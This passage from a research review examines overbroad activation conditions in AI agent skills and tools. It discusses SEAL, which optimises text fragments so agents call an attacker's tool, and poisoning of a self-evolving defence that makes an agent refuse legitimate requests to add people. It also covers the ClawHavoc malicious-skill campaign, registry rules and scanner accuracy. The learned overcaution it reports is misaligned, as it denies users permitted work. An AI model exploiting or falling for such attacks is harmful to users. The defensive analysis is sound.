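The researchers suspected that the models no longer mentioned the corruption in their reasoning. To test this, they wrote the first few words of the reasoning themselves, referring to the corrupted text. Qwen2.5 7B then called the tool at least about 90% of the time, wherever in the task the fragment appeared. SEAL, their improved attack, optimises the fragment so that the model writes such words on its own. This raised the count to 39 of 52 placements on Qwen and 47 on Llama. The fragments also worked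 on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were not used to produce them.

The agents could have ignored the garbled text and continued, so the user didn't need these activations. They don't fit the definition of overbreadth well, though, because the text was in fact garbled and repairing such text was the tool's stated purpose. The attacker also controlled both the tool and the text, whereas in the earlier example of an accounting skill that activates on any file with "invoice" in its name, an outsider exploits a condition that an honest author wrote too loosely. The SEAL experiments make the outsider's attack more plausible but don't test it.

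### Conditions that an agent learns for itself

Some agents write their own activation conditions from experience, which allows an attacker to influence the condition without ever editing it. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, show this with a security system called SED (Self-Evolving Defense). SED learns rules from attacks on an agent and applies them to later requests. Its rules are not tools or skills, but each has a condition that determines when it applies. The poisoning works in four steps:

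- The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent reads, asking it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel.
- The agent obeys, and SED correctly judges the episode harmful.
- A language model writes a rule from the episode. The right rule would forbid membership changes that come from untrusted content, but the model may write one that treats membership changes themselves as unsafe.
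- SED stores the rule, and the agent starts refusing legitimate requests to add or invite people.

One such episode cut the number of legitimate membership and invitation requests completed by an agent running on the model Nemotron from 50 of 50 to 18 of 50, over ten runs of five tasks. The comparison is fair because the unpoisoned system had also learned from an ordinary attack. In a second batch, the agent completed 52% after poisoning. The learned rule therefore wrongly blocked roughly half to two-thirds of the legitimate requests closest to its subject, which is its false activation rate on those requests.

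The rule had no effect on four unrelated tasks, which the agent still completed every time. It also still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials, so a developer who tested only for that would have seen no failures. During later ordinary use, the agent's success on legitimate requests recovered to about 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

Noor and Jiang's method works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. The main results come from one defence, one simulated workplace and five tasks. An effect on gpt-oss-120b was weaker and more variable.

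Evidence on learned skills is thinner. *SkillJack* found risky skills in use on 20.0% of clean tasks, but that was only 3 tasks out of 15. Of the 356 skills in the library, 305 came from poisoned records, so a router had few clean skills to choose from. An agent with one poisoned skill among many good ones might behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also found that two earlier attacks on learned skills, one of them SkillJack, produced a skill with the complete target behaviour in only 3 of 36 attempts on two skill-building systems.

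### How often does this happen by accident?

SED also learned needless restrictions without an attacker. Its judge sometimes classified legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access. Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happened.

Such gaps are common. One of the standard faults in *SkillRevise* (2026), a method for repairing skills, is a skill that steers the agent's work when the skill isn't needed. But false activation rates for untampered skills are hard to find. Attack experiments provide two rough baselines for tools. Lee and colleagues' agents called a neutral, unneeded tool in 0% of runs. Before any attack, Belkhiter and colleagues' models called the wrong function, or none, on 0% to 12% of requests. Both figures come from short lists of tools with distinct jobs, so they probably understate the usual error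 rate.

Total activation counts don't show whether skills suited the task. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) gave agents 83 skills and had them look for flaws in 40 blockchain programs. Depending on the model and the agent software, agents activated skills in anywhere from none to all of the 40 audits. Only OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used them consistently, and no setup activated more than 27 of the 83 skills. For most of these agents the obvious problem was too little activation, but even an agent that activated a skill in every audit may have used skills that didn't suit the program under review.

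*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate skills, discusses a method that cut the activation rate from 100% to 31.5%. This could be a large improvement or a serious loss, depending on how many of the avoided activations were mistakes. The review notes that a valid skill can still be unnecessary at a given moment.

Some systems favour broad trigger conditions by design. *ReSkill* tests each new trigger that responds to the agent's actions by estimating the share of past episodes in which it would have fired at least once. By default, a trigger fails if that share is below half, and the language model that wrote it must revise it after being shown the low rate. The test sets no maximum. A specialised skill that is useful in one episode out of ten would therefore fail unless its trigger were written to fire more often than necessary. The agent later checks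 each loaded skill's notes on when to use it, but by then the skill is already in the context.

Even a low false activation rate can matter when an agent has many skills. Suppose it has 50, and each activates wrongly on 1% of requests, independently of the others. The chance that at least one activates wrongly on a given request is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39,

or about two requests in five. At a rate of 0.1% per skill, the chance falls to about 5%. An experiment that can't distinguish 1% from 0.1% is therefore too coarse to show whether a large library is safe to use.

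### An experiment that would measure it directly

A direct test would keep a capability's code and instructions fixed, change its description, and offer it to an agent for requests inside and outside its purpose. For the recipe skill that converts cups to grams, the experimenter would write several descriptions, each designed to isolate one possible cause.

| Description | What it tests |
|---|---|
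| Accurate and brief | The ordinary rate of mistakes |
| Accurate, with harmless extra detail | Whether length alone matters |
| Accurate, with praise for the skill's quality | Whether praise spreads to unsuitable requests |
| False claim to handle all calculations, without praise or orders | Whether a wider claimed scope causes activation |
| Accurate, with an order to use the skill every time | Whether a command causes activation |

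The experiment would need three groups of requests. The first asks for recipe conversions. The second asks for something that another installed skill does properly, such as working out a mortgage. The third needs no skill, such as a simple sum the model can do alone. People who know what the skill does, but haven't seen the competing descriptions, should sort the requests beforehand and discard any they disagree on. The second and third groups should include many requests that resemble recipe conversions, because ignoring the recipe skill when asked for something unrelated, such as a poem, is very easy.

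The agent's instructions must allow it to use no skill or to ask the user. The experimenter should run each request under every description, in fresh sessions and with the skills in shuffled order. For n out-of-scope requests, let B_i be 1 if the skill activates on request i with the false scope claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let A_i be the same for the accurate description. The effect of the claim is then

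Δ = (1/n) Σ (B_i − A_i),

which is the difference between the two false activation rates. In the second group of requests, a positive Δ would suggest displacement, which the experimenter can confirm by checking whether the agent still used the mortgage skill. In the third group, it would show needless activation. The recipe requests are there to reveal any benefit, since a broader description might also help the skill activate when it should.

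The experiment also needs a definition of activation. The smart contract study counted a skill as active only if the agent read its full content, for instance by loading SKILL.md, and that definition would work here too. The experimenter should separately record whether a search returned the skill, whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the final answer changed. A description might often get the skill loaded but do little damage, because the agent reads the instructions, sees that they concern recipes and ignores them.

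The experiment would need to be larger than most so far. It would need about 280 out-of-scope requests per description to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level, if the groups were independent. Using the same requests for every description may reduce that number. It would also need dozens of different skills, because 280 requests to one recipe skill would reveal little about skills for tax or email. Running it once with a fixed list and once with a search over a large library would show whether a false scope claim still works when the search must first shortlist the skill.

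The environment route needs a separate version of the experiment, in which the skill's description is accurate but loosely worded. The experimenter would give the agent an unrelated job and, in half of the runs, add a harmless file that meets the skill's condition. They would then compare how often the skill activates with and without the file. The file should contain no instructions, so that any difference comes from the condition alone.

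Comparing the effects of the false scope claim and the command would show how much of the problem a filter for commands could remove. If the false claim raised activation only on requests that no other skill could handle properly, a library with suitable skills for most requests would offer some protection.

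## How common are overbroad descriptions in real marketplaces?

Real marketplaces contain overbroad descriptions, but nobody seems to have published a count of them. The available figures cover skills that are malicious, have security flaws, lack guidance or trigger scanner warnings, and a skill can have any of these problems without running outside its purpose. Even ClawHavoc, the best-known attack on a skill registry, provides little evidence of applicability poisoning.

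### What the ClawHavoc skills looked like

In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. The security company Koi (2026), which named the campaign ClawHavoc, checked all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to the campaign. By 16 February, when the registry was nearly four times as large, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

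Jiang and colleagues give a larger figure, 1,184 packages, and cite Koi for it, but it comes from *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by another security company, Antiy. Antiy searched ClawHub's history up to 5 February, so its total includes packages that the registry had already removed. Twelve accounts uploaded the packages, and two of them uploaded 90% of the total (677 and 390).

A typical skill offered something ordinary, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. The attackers claimed in its documentation that the user first had to install a helper program, which was malware. On Macs, it stole passwords, files and cryptocurrency wallets.

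Jiang and colleagues claim that broad descriptions helped these skills activate across many kinds of task, but they give no example or count of such descriptions. Analyses of the campaign by the security companies Koi and Antiy don't support the claim. They document lookalike names, fake installation steps and harmful code, but don't discuss how broad the descriptions were or report when agents activated the skills.

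Judging by the names that Koi published, the campaign may also have covered so many kinds of task because the attackers uploaded large numbers of skills that each did one thing. These included 57 YouTube utilities, 28 tools for the Phantom wallet and 15 trackers of Ethereum transaction fees. Many were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the name. A skill with a narrow name can still have a broad description, so the names don't rule out broad descriptions. Someone would have to read the removed SKILL.md files to find out.

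The attackers also had little need for false activations. Two of the malicious skills did search Polymarket, a prediction market, but opened a backdoor while doing so. A user who asked for exactly what these skills offered would set off the attack. The fake helper programs caused damage when someone followed the installation steps, which could happen before an agent selected the skill for a task.

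Another 29 skills had names resembling ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on skill squatting, a similar technique on earlier voice-assistant platforms, in which systematic speech-recognition errors could route users to an attacker's skill. The user ends up with the wrong skill, as in displacement, but the cause is a mix-up between two names rather than a false claim about what the skill covers.

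### Where the 36.8% figure comes from

Jiang and colleagues correctly describe 36.8% in one passage as the share of skills with at least one security flaw, but in two others they wrongly give it as ClawHub's rate of malicious skills.

The figure comes from the security company Snyk (2026), which scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another catalogue, skills.sh. It found at least one flaw, of any severity, in 1,467 of them, or 36.8%. Many of these flaws involve no ill intent. For example, Snyk flagged 17.7% of ClawHub skills for reading content from third parties, which it acknowledges is often a skill's entire purpose. Human reviewers confirmed malicious payloads in 76 skills, or 1.9%. That is a minimum, because they checked only some of the skills by hand. Snyk's headline, which refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads", may have caused the confusion.

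Other estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks. The *ClawdPwned* audit judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (about 2%) likely to be malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, excluding the most popular skills and those nobody used.

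| Source | Skills examined | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 11.9% | Skills that Koi judged malicious |
| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | 1.9% | Malicious payloads that human reviewers confirmed |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 1.9% | Skills judged likely to be malicious |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | 0.3% | Skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious |
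| Pandey and colleagues, July to August 2026 | 6,309 | About 5% | Skills with an automated threat verdict |

Timing explains part of the variation, because ClawHub removed many malicious skills after the first reports. Differences in definitions matter at least as much. In addition to the 0.3%, ClawHub's review classed 37.8% of skills as "suspicious", a label that covers unclear disclosure and excessive authority as well as possible abuse.

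None of these percentages measures how broad the descriptions are. Snyk's scan, for example, had eight categories of problem, and none concerned how readily a skill activates.

### Why honest authors write broad descriptions

An author usually gains when agents use their capability more often. In the OpenAI developer forum post *Can app metadata and tool descriptions improve how ChatGPT discovers tools*, ManuelDario asked how to get ChatGPT to choose a travel app's tools. The app offered mobile data plans, among other things, and the developer wanted ChatGPT to call the right tool when a user only asked, "Do I need internet for Japan?" The developer also asked whether too many synonyms and examples would make a tool look too broad.

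A reply, apparently from an OpenAI employee, recommended making the tool's intent clear, letting a model write the description, and revising it over many tests. The advice is sensible, but attackers refine descriptions in much the same way, revising and testing until the agent chooses their tool. Broad descriptions would score well if the tests included only requests the tool should handle, but the developer had already proposed adding requests it should not handle.

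Agents also tend to leave useful skills unused, so the Agent Skills guide advises authors to be "pushy". *Skilldex* notes that Anthropic's guide to creating skills also lists this undertriggering as a known failure, and attributes it mostly to descriptions that are too short, generic or badly worded.

The description isn't always at fault, though. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, GPT-5.5 activated skills in every audit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none, although both ran in the same Codex software and had the same skills available. An author who tested only on DeepSeek might conclude that the descriptions needed much stronger wording. But a public skill usually has a single description for all models, so wording strong enough to get DeepSeek to activate the skill might make GPT-5.5 activate it too often.

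Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, ran automated checks on 138,133 public skills and found that 52.3% lacked guidance on when to use them. They also ran a keyword search over 20,000 skills. With queries based on each skill's metadata, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description passed all the checks and 82.6% if it didn't. With queries based only on names and file paths, the rates were 26.7% and 24.3%. These gaps are modest, and agents that choose by reading the descriptions might behave differently.

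The 52.3% doesn't show that descriptions are mostly too narrow, either. A skill described only as helping with documents has no trigger guidance, so a model that rarely loads skills may never load it, while one that loads them readily may load it for every document. The researchers' checks looked for descriptions that were missing, too short, too long or uninformative, not for claims that went beyond what the skill could do.

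### Warnings about legitimate skills

ClawHub publishes an audit of each skill, including warnings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner. The scanner checks for overly broad triggers, among many other risks. According to OpenClaw, these warnings do not automatically block a skill.

In an audit, ClawHub rated Agent Skills, a reference skill that teaches people how to write and test skills, as safe to install. The skill has no executable code, and all 64 antivirus vendors consulted found it clean. But the SkillSpector scanner issued two medium-severity warnings for vague triggers. One was for advising authors to "err on the side of pushy", and the other was for an example description that tells an agent to use a skill even if the user doesn't mention its subject. The stated concern is that authors will copy the example and their skills will also activate when they shouldn't. ClawHub suggests testing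 descriptions on requests that resemble the skill's purpose but fall outside it.

In two other cases, the scanner objected to a skill's own triggers:

- ClawHub's *Skill Sentinel* audit concerns a tool that finds and repairs faulty skill descriptions. SkillSpector warned that phrases such as "skill not working" could activate it during ordinary support or debugging conversations. The audit found no evidence of hidden behaviour, and all 65 antivirus vendors found the skill clean.
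- ClawHub also audited a skill that scans other skills for security problems. SkillSpector warned that it could start running whenever someone discussed installing a skill, and called this "not directly malicious".

These warnings are predictions based on the text, since the scanner didn't measure how often an agent activated the skills by mistake. The audits give each warning a confidence level between 84% and 97%, but these are the scanner's own estimates, not accuracy rates. Still, the cases show that honest authors publish wording a reviewer could reasonably consider too broad.

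Activating an honest skill by mistake can have serious consequences, because the skill acts with whatever access the agent already has. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills in their sample could run commands on the user's computer. About 13% showed signs of accessing passwords or other credentials.

### Tools whose descriptions state no limits

The closest data on tools come from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected metadata for 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers, chosen partly for their popularity on GitHub, and sorted the tools' main descriptions into four levels.

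| What the description contains | Tools | Share | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 1 | 0.05% | 0 |
| Only the tool's basic function | 1,210 | 65.19% | 15 |
| Constraints, such as input requirements or scope of use | 515 | 27.75% | 97 |
| Security restrictions, warnings against misuse or access limits | 130 | 7.00% | 264 |

Therefore, at most about 35% of the descriptions state any limit on when to use the tool. The true share is probably lower, because the third level includes descriptions that only specify what the inputs must look like.

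The other 65% are not necessarily overbroad. One real tool the researchers discuss has the description "Convert a webpage to markdown" (a simple text format). This states no limit, but a model is unlikely to mistake it for a tool that books flights. Exclusions matter more when neighbouring tools do similar things, such as when one converts web pages and another converts PDFs. The study didn't aim to find overbroad descriptions, which would have required comparing each description with what its tool does.

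### What a count would require

SkillSpector's results for all of ClawHub could provide a rough count of broad triggers. Koc and colleagues, of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, released these results for 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 (48.7%) for risks of any kind. The most common category, with 9,641 skills, covers skills that may have more permissions than they need. None of the ten most common categories concerns triggers.

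Broad triggers could still be common. In the three audits described above, the warnings about vague triggers have no category label, so the list may leave them out. The ten categories have 24,236 entries in total, so even if no skill appeared in more than one category, at least 8,620 of the flagged skills had no finding in any of the ten. Warnings about vague triggers could account for many of these or for very few. The public dataset includes codes for the issues found in each skill, so a researcher could probably count these warnings directly.

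The number of skills that a scanner flags as vague may not reflect how often agents activate a skill by mistake. To connect the two, a researcher could test a random sample of flagged and unflagged skills on requests outside each skill's purpose.

*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined marketplace reviews of skills for software engineering. It reports that when SkillSpector flagged a skill and other checks didn't, the reasons often included "overbroad instruction scope". The study doesn't provide a number for overbroad descriptions, and the phrase may refer to how much the instructions allow an agent to do rather than to when the skill activates. For example, a skill that formats dates could activate only when it should and still instruct the agent to read every file on the computer.

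### Can a description reveal intent?

A reviewer who finds an overclaim still has to work out whether it was deliberate, and an honest author who follows the advice to write "pushy" descriptions may write the same sentence as an attacker.

Inaccurate self-description is also too common to be a useful sign of malice. Skill authors can list the tools a skill may use without asking the user for confirmation. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills listed any, and 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. Since only about one skill in twenty received a threat verdict, most of these authors were probably careless or saw no need for a complete list. Understated lists are the opposite of overbroad descriptions, but they show that a mismatch alone is weak evidence of intent.

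Base rates make the inference weaker still. Let m be the share of skills that are malicious, a the share of malicious skills with broad wording, and b the share of honest skills with broad wording. The probability that a broadly worded skill is malicious is then

m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b).

Nobody has measured how often malicious or honest skills use broad wording, but suppose that 60% of malicious skills and 20% of honest ones do. If 0.3% of all skills are malicious, as in ClawHub's automated verdicts from May, a broadly worded skill has about a 0.9% chance of being malicious. If 11.9% are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, the chance is about 29%. In both cases, most broadly worded skills would be honest, even though malicious skills are three times as likely to use broad wording.

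Scanners that look for suspicious language can also mistake harmless instructions for attacks. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes a skill that told an agent not to ask the user for permission before moving to the third phase of a task. A detector treated this as an attempt to bypass permissions, although the instruction only kept a multi-step process moving. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector flagged 32.7% of the skills that the registry's review judged clean.

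In the same data, the review judged 206 skills malicious. SkillSpector had results for only 14 of them, and it flagged all 14. The 192 without results don't show that it misses malicious skills. Fourteen skills are too few to show how well it would do on the rest, and the warnings covered many risks besides broad triggers.

Evidence from outside the description is usually a better guide to intent. In ClawHavoc, this evidence included concealed commands, links to malware and hundreds of near-identical uploads from the same accounts. One malicious skill that Koi found posed as a weather tool and sent the contents of the agent's configuration file to an outside address. A reviewer who checked only for overbroad claims would have had little reason to suspect it.

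## Can rules, tests and scanners keep descriptions narrow?

Because a description rarely reveals its author's intent, the companies that run large directories mostly regulate the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules against overbroad descriptions, but neither defines how broad is too broad. Authors can test a description on requests that should and shouldn't activate the capability. Scanners now also warn about broad triggers, though nobody seems to have published how often those warnings are right.

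### What the two directories require

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* govern the directory that ChatGPT and Codex share. A plugin can contain MCP tools, skills or both. Each tool's description must accurately explain what the tool does, when to use it and what its limits are. It must not recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond the user's explicit intent and the plugin's purpose. OpenAI also bars promotional tool names, such as those containing "best", and descriptions meant to get a tool chosen over another plugin's. These rules would exclude most of the boasts that worked well in the preference experiments.

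The rule on triggering is one of the requirements for MCP tools, so it applies only to plugins that include them. OpenAI automatically scans skills for compliance with its security, privacy and usage policies, and a plugin with only skills must also meet the general listing rules. The listing rules require accuracy, so a description that falsely says a skill can handle every document would break them. It is less clear which rule would prohibit an accurate description that also urges the model to load the skill at every opportunity.

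Anthropic's Software Directory Policy covers MCP servers and skills alike.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the scope rule applies | Descriptions of MCP tools | Descriptions of tools and skills |
| What it requires | No "overly broad triggering" beyond the user's intent and the plugin's purpose | "Narrow, unambiguous" language on what the capability does and when to invoke it |
| What it leaves to the reviewer | What the purpose includes, and how explicit the user's intent must be | How narrow is narrow enough |

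The travel app from the OpenAI forum shows how much judgement this takes. The question "Do I need internet for Japan?" is close to the app's purpose, but a user who asks it hasn't explicitly asked for a data plan. Reviewers might disagree about whether suggesting the app is helpful or a sign that it triggers too broadly.

Anthropic also requires descriptions to match what the software does, and forbids descriptions that cause confusion or conflict with other software in the directory. The second rule could help prevent displacement, but a reviewer would have to compare each new description with the others in the directory.

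Most submissions get a lighter check than that. According to Anthropic's checklist for connectors (MCP servers in its directory), a server first goes through an automatic scan and then, by default, gets a "Community" listing. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic escalates the server to "Verified" review. Such a test can show that a tool works when called, but not that Claude avoids calling it for unsuitable requests. In its directory policy, Anthropic likewise asks developers for at least three example prompts that demonstrate the software's core functions, but not for any prompts where Claude shouldn't use it.

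Some rules about tool structure are easier to enforce because a reviewer can often check them from the input schema. Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading data with changing it, and OpenAI wants a separate tool for each operation. A tool that does one thing also gives its author less justification for a broad description.

### Rewriting an overbroad description

Suppose the invented recipe skill, which converts cups to grams, has this description:

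> Handles numbers, measurements and conversions of all kinds. Use for any calculation.

A narrower version might be:

> Converts ingredient amounts in recipes between volume and weight, such as cups of flour to grams. Use when the user gives an ingredient and an amount and wants a different unit. If the ingredient is missing, ask for it. Do not use for scaling recipes to more servings, oven temperatures, nutrition or measurements outside cooking.

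Under the first two sentences, the skill applies only when the user wants to convert a recipe ingredient to another unit, which rules out mortgages without mentioning them. The skill can't convert an amount without knowing the ingredient, because a cup of sugar weighs much more than a cup of flour. A tool's schema could make the ingredient a required input, but the skill format has no such schema, so the description has to include this requirement.

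The exclusions name only tasks that a model might confuse with this one. A long list of unrelated exclusions would use up space and could make a keyword search return the skill for the very requests it excludes, because a description containing "do not use for mortgages" matches a request about mortgages better than one that never mentions them. The model can still read the exclusion and decline to use the skill, but only after the search has shortlisted it. Codex may also cut exclusions at the end of a description when it shortens the text to fit its initial list.

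*Knowledge Activation* (2026), which proposes packaging a company's knowledge as skills, supplements the prose with structured conditions that a program can check. For the recipe skill, a program could require an ingredient and a unit before showing the skill to the model. This would make part of the applicability condition explicit, but the skill's author would still write that condition, and a dishonest author could make it accept everything.

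A narrow description can also exclude requests that the skill should handle. A user might paste in an American recipe and ask for a version that works in a German kitchen, without mentioning units. The recipe skill would help, but a model that followed its description literally might not load it. The skill's author can find such cases only by testing it with sample requests.

### Testing when a skill activates

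Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* sets out a procedure for this:

- The author writes about 20 realistic requests, of which 8 to 10 should activate the skill and 8 to 10 shouldn't.
- The agent handles each request several times, typically three, because its choices vary.
- A request that should activate the skill passes if it does so in more than half of the runs. A request that shouldn't activate it passes if it does so in fewer than half.
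- The author revises the description using failures on about 60% of the requests. The other 40% serve only to check whether the changes also work on requests that did not guide them.
- After about five rounds, the author keeps the version that did best on the held-out 40%, then tries it on 5 to 10 new requests.

The new requests are needed because the author has used the held-out ones to choose between versions. With only about eight held-out requests, a version can score highest partly by luck.

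The procedure is a sensible way to find gross errors, but the pass mark hides smaller ones. With three runs, an out-of-scope request passes if it activates the skill no more than once. If its true activation rate is f, the chance of passing is

(1 − f)³ + 3f(1 − f)².

A request that wrongly activates the skill 30% of the time therefore passes in 78% of tests. If ten out-of-scope requests each activate the skill 10% of the time, the skill passes all ten tests about 75% of the time. Skill authors would learn more from the activation rates than from the number of passes.

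The sample is also small. Eight held-out requests would include about four out-of-scope ones, each run three times, for 12 runs. Even if none of those runs produced a false activation, the true rate could be as high as 22%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, and repeated runs of the same request are not. The controlled experiment proposed earlier would need about 280 out-of-scope requests per description.

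A test result applies mainly to the model tested. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* attributes the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly to the models themselves, since DeepSeek's activation rate stayed near zero in other agent software too. A skill meant for several models therefore has to be tested on each one. Installing similar skills during the test also helps, since displacement can't occur if the agent has no other skill to choose.

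### Near-misses

Agent Skills recommends near-misses for the out-of-scope half of the test, meaning requests that share words or ideas with the skill's purpose but call for something else. For a skill that analyses CSV files (plain-text tables), a request for a Fibonacci function is a poor test because almost any description would pass it. A better test is a request for a script that copies each row of a CSV file into a database, which involves the same kind of file but no analysis.

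Near-misses can separate a good description from a bad one. Suppose two descriptions never activate a skill on unrelated requests, but one activates it on 2% of near-misses and the other on 30%. A test with only unrelated requests would score them equally. But results on near-misses overstate how often users will run into trouble. If 5% of out-of-scope requests in real use are near-misses, the worse description would wrongly activate the skill on only 1.5% of out-of-scope requests.

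The hard part is deciding which requests are out of scope. In the guide's examples, the skill should activate when a user wants a profit margin column added to an Excel file, but not when a user wants to update the formulas in an Excel budget. Two careful people could label these requests differently. The guide's improved description also names Excel files and contains no exclusions, so a model would have little basis for telling the two apart.

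That description replaces the three words "Process CSV files." It describes the skill's functions more specifically, including summary statistics and charts, but it also covers more situations in which the agent should use the skill. The wider coverage suits an author whose skill rarely activates.

### Why a hostile author can pass

An author's own test set shows whether the description produces the behaviour the author wants. If the recipe skill's author wants it to activate on mortgage questions, they can label them as questions that should activate it. The sweeping description will then pass, and the revision procedure will make it better at attracting mortgage questions. An author could also choose easy out-of-scope requests, or report results only from a model that rarely activates any skill.

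A registry would therefore need independent testers to label the requests. The testers should also take some near-misses from every subject that the description claims to cover. An honest author testing the recipe skill might think of oven temperatures, which are close to its real purpose, but probably not mortgages, which are close only to its false claim.

Jiang and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of applicability conditions but don't describe a procedure. One obstacle is the number of agent runs required. Running 20 requests three times each would take 60 runs per skill, or about four million runs on a single model for the 67,453 ClawHub skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset. A registry could reduce the number by testing only new or changed descriptions and those that a scanner has flagged.

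NVIDIA's *Tier 1* documentation describes an optional check in which a language model scores a skill on nine criteria, including its scope definition and a simulation of how it would respond to suitable and unsuitable requests. The skill must score at least 7 out of 10 on each criterion. This check takes less effort than watching an agent choose, and someone other than the author can run it, but a simulation can't replace observing the agent's actual choices.

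The check is part of NVIDIA's *SkillEvaluator*, which also looks for overlap between skills in a catalogue and runs a real agent on generated tasks with and without the skill being tested. The overlap search could help testers find pairs in which one skill might displace the other. NVIDIA labels the system experimental, and results from the agent runs don't affect whether a skill passes validation.

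### What scanners look for

Two tools, Agent Skills Guard and SkillGuard, use a language model to judge whether a skill's activation scope is appropriate. Jiang and colleagues described both in a February 2026 paper. They therefore overstated the case when they wrote, in the same section, that no current scanner checked whether a skill's activation scope was proportionate to its stated purpose. The claim is more accurate for conventional malware scanners such as VirusTotal, their main example. The evidence for the newer tools was slight, consisting of one evaluation with 39 test cases that covered many kinds of risk.

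NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* now has three rules for what it calls trigger abuse:

| Rule | What it looks for | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overly broad trigger | Triggers that match common words | Medium |
| Shadow command trigger | Triggers that duplicate built-in commands or other skills | High |
| Keyword baiting trigger | Generic triggers designed to maximise activation | Medium |

The rule on shadowing could catch some attempts at displacement. The rule on keyword baiting depends partly on the author's intent.

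The scanner first runs a static search for fixed patterns, which can find a suspiciously common trigger word but can't determine whether a skill really handles "all documents". In an optional second stage, a language model considers context and intent. This helps with vague triggers and with descriptions that don't match a skill's behaviour, according to NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*. NVIDIA describes the mismatch check as a comparison with the skill's code, so the check may not help much with skills that contain only written instructions.

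A broad trigger adds little to the overall score. NVIDIA's scoring adds 10 points for a medium-severity finding and 25 for a high-severity one, and rates any total up to 20 as "SAFE". A skill without executable scripts could therefore have both an overly broad trigger and a keyword-baiting one and still be rated safe. With scripts, the total rises by 30% to 26, which is rated "CAUTION". The language model can apparently rate a trigger more harshly, as in ClawHub's *Skill Test Skill* audit, where a trigger on any time-related words was rated high-severity.

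The scoring also affects registry statistics. In the data that Koc and colleagues published, some skills with one or two SkillSpector warnings and scores of 10 or 20 are still marked "clean". The 48.7% of ClawHub skills that SkillSpector flagged would therefore leave out a skill whose only warning was a medium-severity one about its trigger.

### How accurate are the scanners?

NVIDIA says in its documentation that the language-model stage raises SkillSpector's precision to about 87%, but it doesn't give the data behind the figure. Other researchers have tested the scanner on skills labelled malicious or benign and got very different results.

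| Test | Setup | Malicious skills caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) | Average over five language models | 88.2% | 36.7% of flagged skills |
| The same test | With GPT-5.4 | 99.1% | 38.0% of flagged skills |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Static stage only, skills from new sources | 0% | 3 of 455 benign skills |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) | 65 malicious and 13 benign skills | 20% | 1 of 13 benign skills |

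In the first test, SkillSpector's results depended on the language model it used. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, it caught only 78.6% of the malicious skills. The GPT-5.4 figures would look worse in a real registry. They imply that about half of the test skills were malicious and that the scanner flagged roughly 61% of the benign ones. If only 0.3% of skills were malicious, as in ClawHub's automated verdicts, only about one in 200 flagged skills would be malicious.

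None of these tests measures the trigger rules separately, and they may count a correct trigger warning as an error. If SkillSpector flags an honest skill for a vague trigger, the warning is accurate, but it counts as a false alarm because the skill is labeled "benign".

Other scanners show a similar trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. Sentry's skill scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 benign skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones. The paper attributes the misses to harmful steps that look like plausible prerequisites or ordinary instructions. False claims about scope are hard to detect for much the same reason, since they can look like ordinary product descriptions.

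Running a skill can reveal problems that reading it misses. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs skills in simulated environments and checks whether their actions fit their advertised purpose. On one benchmark it caught 96.12% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15% of benign ones, compared with 43% to 54% for scanners that used language models or agents. But it examines what a skill does once it runs, so the recipe skill could pass by handling recipes as intended, even if its description attracted mortgage questions. *SkillScope* (2026) is even less relevant to whether descriptions stay narrow, because the scope it examines is the set of privileges a skill needs for a task.

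Measuring the description alone has its own difficulty. *SkillAxe*, which compares the embeddings of a description's trigger phrases, has a measure called coverage breadth, the average distance between those phrases:

breadth = average of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) over all pairs of trigger phrases i and j,

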